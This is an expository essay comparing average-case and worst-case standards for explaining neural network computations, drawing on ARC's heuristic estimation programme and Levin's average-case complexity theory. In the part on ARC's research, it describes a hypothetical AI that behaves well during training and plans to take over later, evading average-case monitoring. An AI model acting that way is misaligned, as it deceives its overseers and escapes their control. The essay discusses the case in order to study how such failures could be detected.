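# Average-case and worst-case standards for explaining computations

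## Explaining a computation, and what can be averaged

A computation turns an input into an output by a fixed sequence of simple steps. In a Boolean circuit, the input is a string of bits and the steps are logic gates such as AND and OR. In a neural network, the steps are multiplications by large tables of numbers (the weights), with simple nonlinear functions in between. Someone who has the circuit diagram or the weights can inspect every step but may still not know why the circuit outputs 1 about half the time, or why the network answers most questions correctly.

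Here, an explanation of a computation is information about its structure that an algorithm can use to derive some property of its output. The property is usually an average, such as how often a circuit outputs 1 on random bits. We can require explanations to work in every case or only on average. Computer scientists faced the same choice about algorithms. Leonid Levin's theory of average-case complexity deals with problems that are easy on typical instances even if some instances are very hard.

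### What counts as an explanation

Most people who study the insides of neural networks want explanations that a human can read. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), drops that requirement. ARC researches ways to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. The explanations it proposes are written in a formal language and may be as large and unreadable as the network itself. An algorithm takes the explanation, which ARC also calls advice, and the network's weights, and returns an estimate of a quantity such as the network's average output.

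Running a circuit on many random inputs also gives an estimate of its average output. ARC does not count this as an explanation, because sampling can show that the average is near 0.49 but not why. ARC wants a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that calculates the average from the gates or weights without relying on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

A proof does supply a reason, but tight bounds tend to require long proofs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on an algorithmic task, then wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the tightest bound but makes the proof very long. Stating that the accuracy is at least 0% takes one line but is useless. Proofs that exploit structure in the weights fall in between, and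 the shorter they get, the looser their bounds. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the strictness of proof. A proof has to account for every way in which parts of the network might interact, even where the interaction is irrelevant to why the network works, and it has to assume the worst case for each.

ARC concludes that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from one toy model, but mathematical experience supports it, because it is very hard to prove that something *lacks* structure. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π behave like random digits. ARC's estimate of the toy transformer's accuracy was much closer to the truth than the proven bounds were. Unlike a proven lower bound, though, an estimate can be higher than the true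 accuracy.

### The presumption of independence

If nobody can prove a lack of structure, one can still assume it until somebody points some structure out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, make this into a rule. Given estimates for the probabilities of two events $A$ and $B$, and no knowledge of how they are related, presume that they are independent:

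$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B).$$

The presumption is defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn it. The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so the rule predicts about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin pairs below $N$. All known corrections raise this figure by only about 30%. But the same rule predicts just as many pairs of *consecutive* primes, which is far too many, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Someone has to notice this and correct the estimate.

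A tiny circuit shows the whole procedure. Take

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

and feed it three independent fair bits. Each inner gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Treating the two inner gates as independent gives $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$. The circuit in fact outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, so the truth is $1/8$.

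The estimate is too low because both inner gates read $x_2$. This observation is the explanation, and an algorithm can use it by splitting on the shared bit. When $x_2 = 0$, the output is always 0. When $x_2 = 1$, the output is $x_1$ AND $x_3$. These two bits are independent, so the presumption of independence holds again and gives $1/4$. Averaging the two cases gives $1/2 \times 0 + 1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$.

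An error of a factor of two compounds as more gates share a bit. Suppose ten AND gates share one input bit, each has a private second bit, and a final AND combines their outputs. Treating the gates as independent gives a probability of about one in a million that the final output is 1, while the true probability is one in 2,048. Sharing can also make the estimate too high. In a three-input circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, the last gate is an XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Treating all gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that it outputs 1. The true probability is 2/8, because the two gates that feed the XOR have an input in common and so agree more often than independent gates would.

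Structure and explanations both come in degrees. ARC proposes to score an explanation in bits of surprise, by adding the number of bits needed to state the explanation's patterns to the surprise that remains once one knows them. ARC's test case is a circuit with eight input bits that outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs. With no explanation, each output is treated as equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. The first pattern is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and lowers the total to about 107. Adding that the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half lowers the total to 23 bits, with no surprise left, because anything OR its own negation is TRUE. The best explanation in this case is therefore a proof. For a circuit that scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash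 function, ARC expects no explanation better than "treat the output as random". The score depends on what one takes as the default before finding any pattern, so it is less objective than a score in bits may seem.

True information about structure can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give a simple case in which three unknown quantities $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that $A = 1$, and the estimate moves to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the valid proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who wants to mislead can usually do so by choosing which arguments to present. So even a sound explanation helps only on average, and one has to specify what the average is taken over.

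### Three averages

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input or every instance. An average-case guarantee holds in expectation, or for most cases, under a stated probability distribution. An input is what a fixed circuit or network runs on. An instance is the particular problem an algorithm is given. When the algorithm's task is to explain a network, the instance is the network itself.

The two kinds of guarantee are easy to combine. For example, the rule that treats all gates as independent is exact on every circuit where no input or gate feeds more than one place. This is a worst-case guarantee over circuits, but the quantity the rule computes is an average over inputs. Calling the rule "good on average" or "good in the worst case" is therefore useless without saying what the average or worst case is taken over.

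For neural networks there are three averages to keep apart. Write $M_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$.

An average over inputs keeps the network fixed: $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, borrow a term from statistical physics and call this a *quenched* average. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network.)

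An average over networks lets the weights vary. Much of deep learning theory fixes an input and studies the output over random weights, which is an *annealed* average and describes the whole population of networks instead of any member of it. Wu and colleagues use the weights differently. Their algorithm, $G$, receives the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's quenched average. They bring in random weights only to score the algorithm:

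$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(G(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\Big].$$

$G$ estimates the inner average, which is over inputs. The outer average, over networks, measures how far off those estimates typically are. A small value means that $G$ does well on most random networks, though it may still fail completely on some.

The average can also be taken over the randomness in training. A training run starts from random weights and takes its data in random order, and a single random seed can determine all of those choices. In one version of its goal, the Alignment Research Center asks for a second algorithm that follows the training run and builds the explanation alongside the network, with an error that is small on average over seeds. This is also an average over networks, because each seed produces one, but the distribution is very different from that of random weights. Training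 selects weights that perform well, which are extremely rare among random ones, so a theorem about random weights may fail for every network that anyone would want to use.

| Average over | What stays fixed | A guarantee of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One network | This network fails on at most 0.1% of random inputs | Which inputs make up the 0.1%; how any other network behaves |
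| Networks with random weights | The architecture and the distribution of inputs | The estimator's squared error is small on average over random weights | The error on any particular network, especially one that training or an adversary selected |
| Training runs | The training procedure | The estimator's squared error is small on average over seeds | The error on the one run whose network goes into use; networks from other procedures |

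Averaging over networks and inputs together hides how the failures are distributed. Suppose a developer trains a thousand networks and finds a failure rate of 0.1% over all networks and inputs. Every network might fail on one input in a thousand, or 999 networks might never fail while the remaining one fails on every input. The pooled rate is the same in both cases, so a user cannot infer from it how often their own network fails.

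### The research programme and its puzzle

ARC's programme began with a 2022 paper in which Christiano and colleagues sought a general "heuristic estimator", a program that takes in arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess. They listed properties a sensible estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all of them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that mechanistic estimators can be as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time. In a 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues beat that target for wide networks with random weights, but the problem remains open for trained networks. When Paul Christiano came back to lead ARC in August 2026, he described the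 programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely to be right and gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations mainly for two purposes, both mentioned in its *Research update*. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag an input on which a model's output arises for a different reason than it did on reference data. Low probability estimation would assign probabilities to outputs too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Work on anomaly detection is less advanced. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC member speaking for himself writes that it is mostly on hold and that nobody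 has yet stated the hope behind it as a well-defined conjecture.

An average-case standard fits neither purpose well. Averaging makes the task feasible because the estimator can ignore unusual interactions and unusual networks that a proof would have to rule out. But the failures that ARC worries about may come from exactly these unusual cases. An estimated failure rate that is typically off by 0.001 is decent on average, but it cannot distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails once in a million inputs. Over a billion uses, the second network would fail about a thousand times.

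The failure may also have probability zero on every input distribution anyone checks. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, described such a case to Mark Xu of ARC, in which an AI system plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu added the assumption that training only runs to day 40. An estimate of the system's average behaviour over training inputs can then be perfectly accurate without reflecting the plan at all. A small average error over networks also allows the estimator to be badly wrong on a few of them, and an adversary who chose the weights could have picked one of those few.

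## Levin's theory of problems that are easy on average

Levin's theory concerns a class of yes/no problems called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In satisfiability, for example, an instance is a logical formula, and the question is whether some setting of its variables makes it true. Such a setting is the proof. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length $n$. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (in short, that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

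If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for satisfiability fails on some formulas, but those failures could be rare. Heuristics often do well in practice, and *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) describes their effectiveness on practical instances of NP-hard problems as surprising. An early success was Richard Karp's 1977 algorithm for the travelling salesman problem in the plane. Bogdanov and Trevisan recount in *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) that such results led people to ask whether some problems in NP have no good algorithm even for typical instances, and how one would prove it.

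Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average. Worst-case hardness alone is no use to them, because a cipher that is hard to break for only a few keys is worthless. They need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Such functions can exist only if some problem in NP is hard on average.

Levin founded the general theory in 1984 in a one-page paper. The theory's basic object is the distributional problem, a pair $(L, D)$ where $L$ is a yes/no problem and $D$ gives a probability distribution $D_n$ over instances of each size $n$. For example, pairing satisfiability with a distribution over formulas with $n$ variables and $10n$ random clauses makes it a distributional problem. The average in this theory is over instances, so its counterpart for explanations is an average over networks.

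### Why expected running time is the wrong average

The obvious definition would count an algorithm as fast on average if its expected running time is polynomial. Let $T(x)$ be the number of steps an algorithm takes on instance $x$. Suppose that it takes $2^n$ steps on a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the instances and $n$ steps on all others. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = (1-2^{-n})\cdot n + 2^{-n}\cdot 2^n < n+1.$$

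Now suppose that a second algorithm does the same job but takes the square of the time:

$$\mathbb{E}[T^2] = (1-2^{-n})\cdot n^2 + 2^{-n}\cdot 2^{2n} > 2^n.$$

For $n = 100$, the first average is about 101 steps and the second exceeds $10^{30}$. Yet both algorithms are slow on the same tiny set of instances, and the second takes only $n^2$ steps on all the others, so it is absurd to call one fast and the other slow.

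A Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with one tape may need the square of the time that a machine with two tapes takes, so the obvious definition, polynomial expected time, would make "easy on average" depend on the model of computer. That definition also fails when programmers combine algorithms. Goldreich's *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity* describes a program that runs for $2^{n/2}$ steps on a fraction $2^{-n/2}$ of instances and for $n^2$ steps otherwise. When it runs for $t$ steps, it calls a subroutine once, on a string of length $\sqrt{t}$. If the subroutine takes cubic time, the call takes $t^{3/2}$ steps. On the slow instances this is $2^{3n/4}$ steps, which adds $2^{n/4}$ to the average. The combined program therefore has exponential expected time, even though the original program has polynomial expected time and the subroutine has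 polynomial worst-case time.

The median, by contrast, is too lenient. An algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on two thirds of instances and $2^n$ on the rest has a polynomial median, but few people would call it typically fast. Using the 99th percentile instead would be stricter, but any choice of percentile is arbitrary.

Levin's repair is to take a root before averaging. An algorithm runs in average polynomial time if, for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

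$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_n}\big[T(x)^{\varepsilon}\big] = O(n),$$

where $O(n)$ means at most a constant times $n$. The first algorithm above passes with $\varepsilon = 1$. The squared one passes with $\varepsilon = 1/2$, because the root undoes the squaring and the expectation is again below $n+1$. In general, if $T$ passes with exponent $\varepsilon$, then $T^k$ passes with $\varepsilon/k$, so polynomial slowdowns never matter. The algorithm with the polynomial median fails, as it should: its slow third contributes $\tfrac13\cdot 2^{\varepsilon n}$, which is exponential for every positive $\varepsilon$.

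The root may look like a trick. Goldreich's defence is that the worst-case requirement $T(x) \le n^c$ is the same as $T(x)^{1/c} \le n$ when it has to hold for every $x$. The two versions only come apart when one averages them, and there is no prior reason to average the first and not the second. (Levin himself, when asked to motivate the definition, sometimes just replied that it was the natural one.)

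An equivalent version is easier to interpret. For some polynomial $p$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$, and for every $t$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_n}[T(x) \ge t] \le \frac{p(n)}{t^{\varepsilon}}.$$

An algorithm may take arbitrarily long on some instances if longer times are correspondingly rarer. In the running example, the chance of needing $t$ steps or more is at most $n/t$ for the first algorithm and $n/\sqrt{t}$ for the one whose running time is the square of the first's.

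Levin's condition implies this tail bound by Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$. One applies it to $T^\varepsilon$. For the converse, suppose the tail bound holds with $p(n) = n^c$, and average $T^\eta$ for the smaller exponent $\eta = \varepsilon/(c+2)$. Summing the tail gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T^{\eta}] \le n + \sum_{t\ge n} n^c\, t^{-(c+2)} \le n + \sum_{t \ge 1} t^{-2} = n + O(1).$$

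### "Don't know" and wrong answers

In practice, people set a time limit rather than wait $2^n$ steps for an answer, and instances that exceed the limit go unanswered. An errorless heuristic scheme makes the limit adjustable. It takes an instance $x$ and a tolerance $\delta$, runs in time polynomial in $n/\delta$, and outputs either the correct answer or "don't know". On instances drawn from $D_n$, it outputs "don't know" with probability at most $\delta$.

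Having such a scheme is equivalent to having an algorithm that runs in average polynomial time. An algorithm of this kind becomes a scheme if we stop it after $(p(n)/\delta)^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps and output "don't know" if it has not finished. By the tail bound, this fails with probability at most $\delta$. Conversely, a scheme becomes such an algorithm if we run it with $\delta = 1/2$, then $1/4$, then $1/8$, and so on until it produces an answer. After $k$ rounds, at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the instances remain unsolved, and the time spent is polynomial in $n$ and $2^k$, which is the trade-off in the tail bound. The process always ends, because once $\delta$ is smaller than the probability of an instance $x$, the scheme cannot output "don't know" on $x$ without exceeding the allowed failure probability.

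The scheme also takes longer when it may leave fewer instances unanswered. Suppose it takes $(n/\delta)^2$ steps and $n = 1{,}000$. Reducing the unanswered fraction $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million raises the time per instance from $10^{10}$ steps to $10^{18}$. Answering all $2^n$ strings of length $n$ under the uniform distribution requires $\delta$ to be below $2^{-n}$, which makes the time exponential again.

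An error-prone heuristic always answers, but it may be wrong, without warning, with probability at most $\delta$ over instances. Replacing "don't know" with a guess turns an errorless heuristic into an error-prone one. The reverse is much harder, as random formulas show. Take $n$ variables and $10n$ random clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on the variables to hold. A given setting of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability $7/8$, so the expected number of settings that satisfy all the clauses is $2^n (7/8)^{10n} \approx 0.53^n$. For $n = 100$ this is below $10^{-27}$. A program that prints "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula is therefore an excellent error-prone heuristic. An errorless heuristic would have to establish, for most of these formulas, that no setting works, and no known polynomial-time algorithm does this. As *Roughly Polynomial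 Time* (2016) points out, a trivial rule of this kind cannot be errorless, and recognising when to output "don't know" may itself be hard.

ARC's estimators for random networks are error-prone in this sense because they return a number for every network. An errorless estimator would be more useful for safety because its "don't know" answers could serve as an alarm.

In the 1990s, Russell Impagliazzo asked whether one can always convert an error-prone heuristic for an NP problem into an errorless one, and the question is still open. Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, connected it to another old question, whether NP-complete problems have instance checkers. An instance checker for a problem $L$ takes an instance and any program that supposedly solves $L$, and it can run the program on inputs it chooses. If the program is correct on every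 input, the checker outputs the right answer with high probability. Even if the program is faulty, the checker must, with high probability, output either the right answer or "don't know".

With a checker, the conversion is simple. Use the error-prone heuristic as the program. The checker asks only polynomially many questions, so if the heuristic's error rate on questions of that kind is low enough, then for most instances every reply is correct and so is the final answer. For the other instances the checker's guarantee against faulty programs applies, and wrong answers become "don't know". Hirahara and Santhanam proved a converse too. For NP-complete problems, a conversion that fixes all its questions in advance exists exactly when a checker of the same kind exists that only has to work on average over instances. (Both may use a limited amount of extra information for each instance size.)

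They also closed the gap completely in two smaller settings. The first is problems in P, with heuristics that must be circuits of very small depth. The second is problems where every "yes" and every "no" has exactly one short proof, with ordinary polynomial-time heuristics. Their method relies on verifying both answers with short proofs, which isn't known to be possible for all NP problems. A satisfying setting proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula.

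Hirahara and Nanashima (2022), in *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, explain part of the difficulty. Many proofs in complexity theory stay valid when every algorithm gains access to the same extra subroutine, called an oracle. Hirahara and Nanashima constructed an oracle that gives every problem in NP good error-prone heuristics under every distribution that an efficient program can generate, but leaves some problems without good errorless heuristics, even among circuits of nearly exponential size. A proof that closes the gap for NP therefore has to use a method that fails when algorithms have access to oracles.

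The difference between errorless and error-prone heuristics can matter a great deal. The Levin–Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the smallest value, over all programs that print the string, of the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (Liu and Pass, 2023) shows that deciding whether a string's complexity is at most $k$ is hard for errorless heuristics exactly when exponential time is more powerful than randomised polynomial time, which almost everyone believes. The problem is hard for error-prone heuristics exactly when one-way functions exist (in a version that only has to be secure for infinitely many input lengths). If the two kinds of heuristic were equally powerful on this problem, a mild assumption about exponential time would be enough to guarantee these one-way functions, which are the foundation of cryptography.

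### Reductions and domination

NP-completeness is defined using reductions. A reduction from $L$ to $L'$ is a polynomial-time function $f$ that turns each instance $x$ of $L$ into an instance $f(x)$ of $L'$ with the same answer. An algorithm that solves $L'$ on every instance can therefore be used to solve $L$. This argument doesn't work for algorithms that are only good on average, because $f$ may send every instance of $L$ to the few instances on which the algorithm for $L'$ fails.

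Even simple padding can stop a reduction from $L$ to $L'$ from preserving average-case easiness. Suppose the reduction $f$ appends $n$ zeros to an $n$-bit string, and both problems have uniformly random instances. Only a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the $2n$-bit strings end in $n$ zeros, so a heuristic for $L'$ can output "don't know" on all of them and still solve almost every instance. It would then be useless for solving $L$ through $f$. Goldreich remarks that most reductions in the theory of NP-completeness similarly map all instances to some "pathological" subcase.

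Levin therefore added a second condition, domination. A reduction from $(L, D)$ to $(L', D')$ must satisfy, for some polynomials $p$ and $m$ and every instance $y$ of $L'$,

$$\sum_{x:\, f(x)=y} D_n(x) \le p(n)\, D'_{m(n)}(y).$$

The left side is the probability of producing $y$ by drawing $x$ from $D_n$ and applying $f$. The right side is $p(n)$ times the probability of drawing $y$ from $D'$ at the new instance size, $m(n)$. In the padding example, the two probabilities are $2^{-n}$ and $2^{-2n}$, so their ratio is $2^n$ and the condition fails.

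When the condition holds, the transfer has a short proof. Run the algorithm for $L'$ with tolerance $\delta/p(n)$, and let $B$ be the set of instances on which it fails, so that $B$ has probability at most $\delta/p(n)$ under $D'$. Summing the inequality over $B$ shows that $f(x)$ is in $B$ with probability at most $p(n)\cdot\delta/p(n) = \delta$. With $p(n) = 1{,}000$, a failure rate of one in a million becomes at most one in a thousand. The argument works whether the algorithm fails by answering "don't know", giving a wrong answer or timing out. The same factor bounds how much the failure rate can grow under any change of distribution that satisfies the inequality.

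Domination makes even basic facts harder to prove. Given a program that answers yes/no questions about solutions, the textbook way to find a solution is to build it one bit at a time, checking at each step whether some solution begins with the bits chosen so far. Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989), in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, observed that this violates domination because, under the natural distribution on such questions, a question containing the correct first half of an $n$-bit solution is rarer than the original instance by a factor of about $2^{n/2}$. Their reduction instead adds a random constraint that, with probability at least a half, leaves exactly one solution, and then queries each bit of that solution separately. These questions are about as common as the original instances. So if the yes/no problems in NP are easy on average, finding solutions is too.

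### Which distributions to allow

Requiring an algorithm to do well on average under every distribution would amount to requiring it to do well in the worst case. Levin showed that a single distribution can have the same effect. In the version that Bogdanov and Trevisan present, a string $x$ has probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of its shortest description, so strings with short descriptions are more likely.

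Suppose that a polynomial-time heuristic errs with probability at most $1/n^3$ under this distribution. If it errs on any instance of length $n$, let $x$ be the first such instance in alphabetical order. The phrase "the first instance of length $n$ on which this heuristic errs" describes $x$, and apart from a constant part it only has to state $n$, which takes about $\log n + 2\log\log n$ bits. Because the distribution gives high probability to instances with short descriptions, $x$ has probability at least about $1/(n \log^2 n)$, which exceeds $1/n^3$ for large $n$. This contradicts the assumption, so the heuristic errs on at most finitely many instances, and a short lookup table can correct those.

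The theory therefore needs a restricted class of distributions, and Levin chose the polynomial-time computable ones, such as the uniform distribution. For these, an algorithm can calculate the total probability of all strings up to $x$ in alphabetical order in polynomial time. Ben-David and colleagues proposed the wider class of samplable distributions, where an efficient program only has to generate instances with the right probabilities. This class covers practically any distribution one might meet, since some efficient process presumably generates real-life instances.

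Every computable distribution is samplable, because a program can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search to find the string whose interval of the cumulative probability contains it. If one-way functions exist, however, some samplable distributions are not computable. Ben-David and colleagues proved this with a program that picks a random $x$, computes $y = f(x)$ for a one-way function $f$, and outputs $y$ along with the first few bits of $x$. Such pairs are easy to generate, but a pair has positive probability only if its bits begin an $x$ that $f$ maps to $y$. Anyone who could compute the probabilities could therefore recover such an $x$ bit by bit and invert $f$.

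When a distribution is computable, anyone can work back from an instance to random bits that would have generated it, so a hard instance is hard even for the person who made it. But with a samplable distribution, the person who made the instance may know the answer even though nobody else can find it.

### Problems that are as hard as any

A distributional problem is complete if it is in the class and every problem in the class reduces to it with domination. A good-on-average algorithm for a complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class. The standard example is bounded halting. An instance consists of a nondeterministic machine $M$ (one that may guess a proof and then check it), a string $x$ and a time limit $t$, and the question is whether $M$ can accept $x$ within $t$ steps. One draws a random instance by flipping coins to write down $M$ and $x$, so its probability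 is roughly $2^{-|M|}\cdot 2^{-|x|}$, where the bars denote length.

Completeness is almost immediate if we ignore distributions. Any problem $L$ in NP has a machine $M$ that decides it, and the reduction maps $x$ to an instance made up of $M$, $x$ and a long enough time limit. Once distributions are included, this reduction can violate the domination condition. For example, if $D$ gives some 1,000-bit string a probability of $1/10$, the reduction maps that string to an instance with a probability below $2^{-1000}$.

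Yuri Gurevich's proof, which Goldreich presents in full, compresses $x$ first. For a computable distribution there is an efficient code $C$ that gives different strings different codewords and satisfies

$$|C(x)| \le 1 + \min\Big\{|x|,\ \log_2 \frac{1}{D(x)}\Big\}.$$

The code for a likely string comes from its place in the cumulative distribution. In Goldreich's example, the total probability of all strings up to 1010 is 0.10000 in binary, and the total up to 1011 is 0.10101111. The string 1011 therefore has a probability of about 0.18 in decimal. The two totals agree on their first two binary digits, 10, and these identify 1011. A leading 1 marks this kind of codeword, so the code for 1011 is 110. A string $x$ with probability $2^{-|x|}$ or less is encoded as 0 followed by $x$ itself.

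The new reduction maps $x$ to an instance consisting of a machine $M'$, the codeword $C(x)$ and a time limit. $M'$ recovers $x$ from the codeword and then runs $M$. A random string equals $C(x)$ with probability of about $2^{-|C(x)|}$, which is at least $D(x)/2$ by the bound on the code's length. $M'$ is the same for all instances of $L$, so its description reduces the probability by only a constant factor, and the remaining losses are polynomial, so domination holds. In effect, compression turns samples from any computable distribution into nearly uniform ones.

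Levin's own complete problem was about tiling. The input is a set of marked tiles and the start of a row, and the task is to decide whether the tiles can fill a square so that neighbouring marks match. A tiling can represent a computation. Each row is a snapshot of the machine at one step, and the matching rule ensures that each snapshot follows from the last.

Compression fails for samplable distributions. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one, so no efficient code can shorten its output to the length of the seed. Ben-David and colleagues found a problem that is complete for samplable distributions, but its distribution is an artificial mixture of the outputs of all sampling programs that run in quadratic time. Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that this mixture is unnecessary. If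 bounded halting is easy on average under its nearly uniform distribution, then every problem in NP is easy on average under every samplable distribution.

Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a proof that replaces the fixed code with a random one. The reduction picks random bits $r$ and encodes $x$ as $r$ together with a scrambled summary of $x$ that depends on $r$. The summary must be long enough to distinguish $x$ from most other likely strings, but short enough to look uniform. Choosing the length requires extra information about $x$, in essence its probability. The reduction cannot compute this, so it tries every possible value. This step requires finding solutions instead of answering yes/no questions, so the proof relies on the result of Ben-David and colleagues that the two are equally easy on average.

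The theorem makes the theory robust, since the uniform distribution is already as hard as any that an efficient process can generate. But the complete problems are artificial. Goldreich reports Noam Livne's finding that all natural NP-complete problems have versions that are complete in Levin's sense, but with contrived distributions. Nobody has proved completeness for a natural problem with a natural distribution, such as subset sum with uniformly random numbers or random satisfiability. Many researchers believe that random satisfiability is hard for certain numbers of clauses, but they cannot yet use the theory to confirm it.

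### Whether NP is easy on average

Even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might still be easy on average under every samplable distribution. Impagliazzo called this world Heuristica. The best evidence that we do not live in Heuristica is a theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, which shows that if every problem in NP were easy on average under every computable distribution, nondeterministic and deterministic exponential time would be equal. Whenever one machine can check a proof in $2^{O(n)}$ steps, another could then decide in $2^{O(n)}$ steps, with a larger constant in the exponent, whether such a proof exists.

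The proof uses instances that consist only of ones. A string of $N$ ones encodes only its length $N$, which takes about $\log_2 N$ digits to write in binary. Time polynomial in $N$ is therefore exponential in the number of digits. Ronald Book had shown that nondeterministic and deterministic exponential time differ exactly when some problem about strings of ones is in NP but not in P. For such a problem, take the distribution that puts all its weight at size $N$ on the string of $N$ ones. The average of $T^\varepsilon$ is then its value on that string. If this is $O(N)$, then $T$ is $O(N^{1/\varepsilon})$, which is polynomial, so the problem is easy on average exactly when it is easy in the worst case.

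Although the distribution does no averaging, the theorem has consequences for ordinary random instances because bounded halting is complete. The reduction compresses a string of ones to almost nothing, so it produces short programs with long time limits, which come up fairly often in random draws. Hence, if the two exponential-time classes differ, bounded halting is hard on average under its nearly uniform distribution.

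The assumption that some NP problems are hard on average is stronger than P ≠ NP, and nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP. The natural approach is a reduction that turns any algorithm that does well on average into one that works on every instance. Such reductions exist for some larger classes, whose hardest problems are as hard on average as in the worst case. For NP-complete problems, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that no reduction can do this if it fixes its questions to the algorithm in advance and uses only the answers, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, report that whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness is open even for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that includes NP. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if the whole hierarchy is easy on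 average, then all of it can be solved in the worst case in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is faster than exponential but far slower than polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues show that improving this bound to polynomial time is equivalent to relating two versions of a problem about how far strings can be compressed, and that no proof that still holds when oracles are added can achieve it.

It also matters whether the distribution is chosen before or after the algorithm. Goldberg and colleagues cite a result of Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma that if NP has no fast randomised algorithms, then for every fixed algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it errs often. Under that assumption, an adversary who knows the algorithm can choose a distribution that defeats it. But because the distribution may depend on the algorithm, the result does not give one problem that is hard on average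 for all algorithms.

Solving NP-complete problems quickly on every instance seems out of reach. Levin's theory replaced that requirement with a precise, weaker one, that problems be solved quickly on average. It then identified problems that fail even the weaker requirement if any problem does. An estimator that only has to explain typical networks also has an easier task, but that task may still not be feasible.

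## Which questions about a circuit get easier on average

Let the instance be a circuit $C$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit, and let $p$ be the fraction of its $2^n$ inputs on which it outputs 1. Someone might want to estimate $p$ to within some error, decide whether $p$ is above zero, or compute $p$ exactly. For an arbitrary circuit, these tasks differ enormously in difficulty.

### Averages, rare outputs and exact counts

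Random sampling estimates $p$ easily. Run $C$ on $m$ random inputs and report the fraction $\hat p$ that give 1. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\Pr\big[|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

About 73,000 runs are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, whether the circuit has 20 input bits or 20 million. This holds for every circuit, and the chance of failure comes only from the random draw of inputs.

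Doing the same without randomness is an open problem. A randomised algorithm working on a fixed instance is itself a circuit, whose input bits are the algorithm's coin flips. If the right answer is "yes", this circuit outputs 1 on at least two thirds of the possible sequences of flips, and otherwise on at most one third. So a deterministic polynomial-time method that estimated $p$ to within 0.1 for every circuit would make randomness unnecessary for every yes/no problem that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect such a method exists. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that such a method exists if some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits. But finding the method would prove lower bounds on circuit size that nobody knows how to prove. A deterministic mechanistic estimator that worked on every circuit,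 with no advice, would therefore be a major breakthrough in complexity theory.

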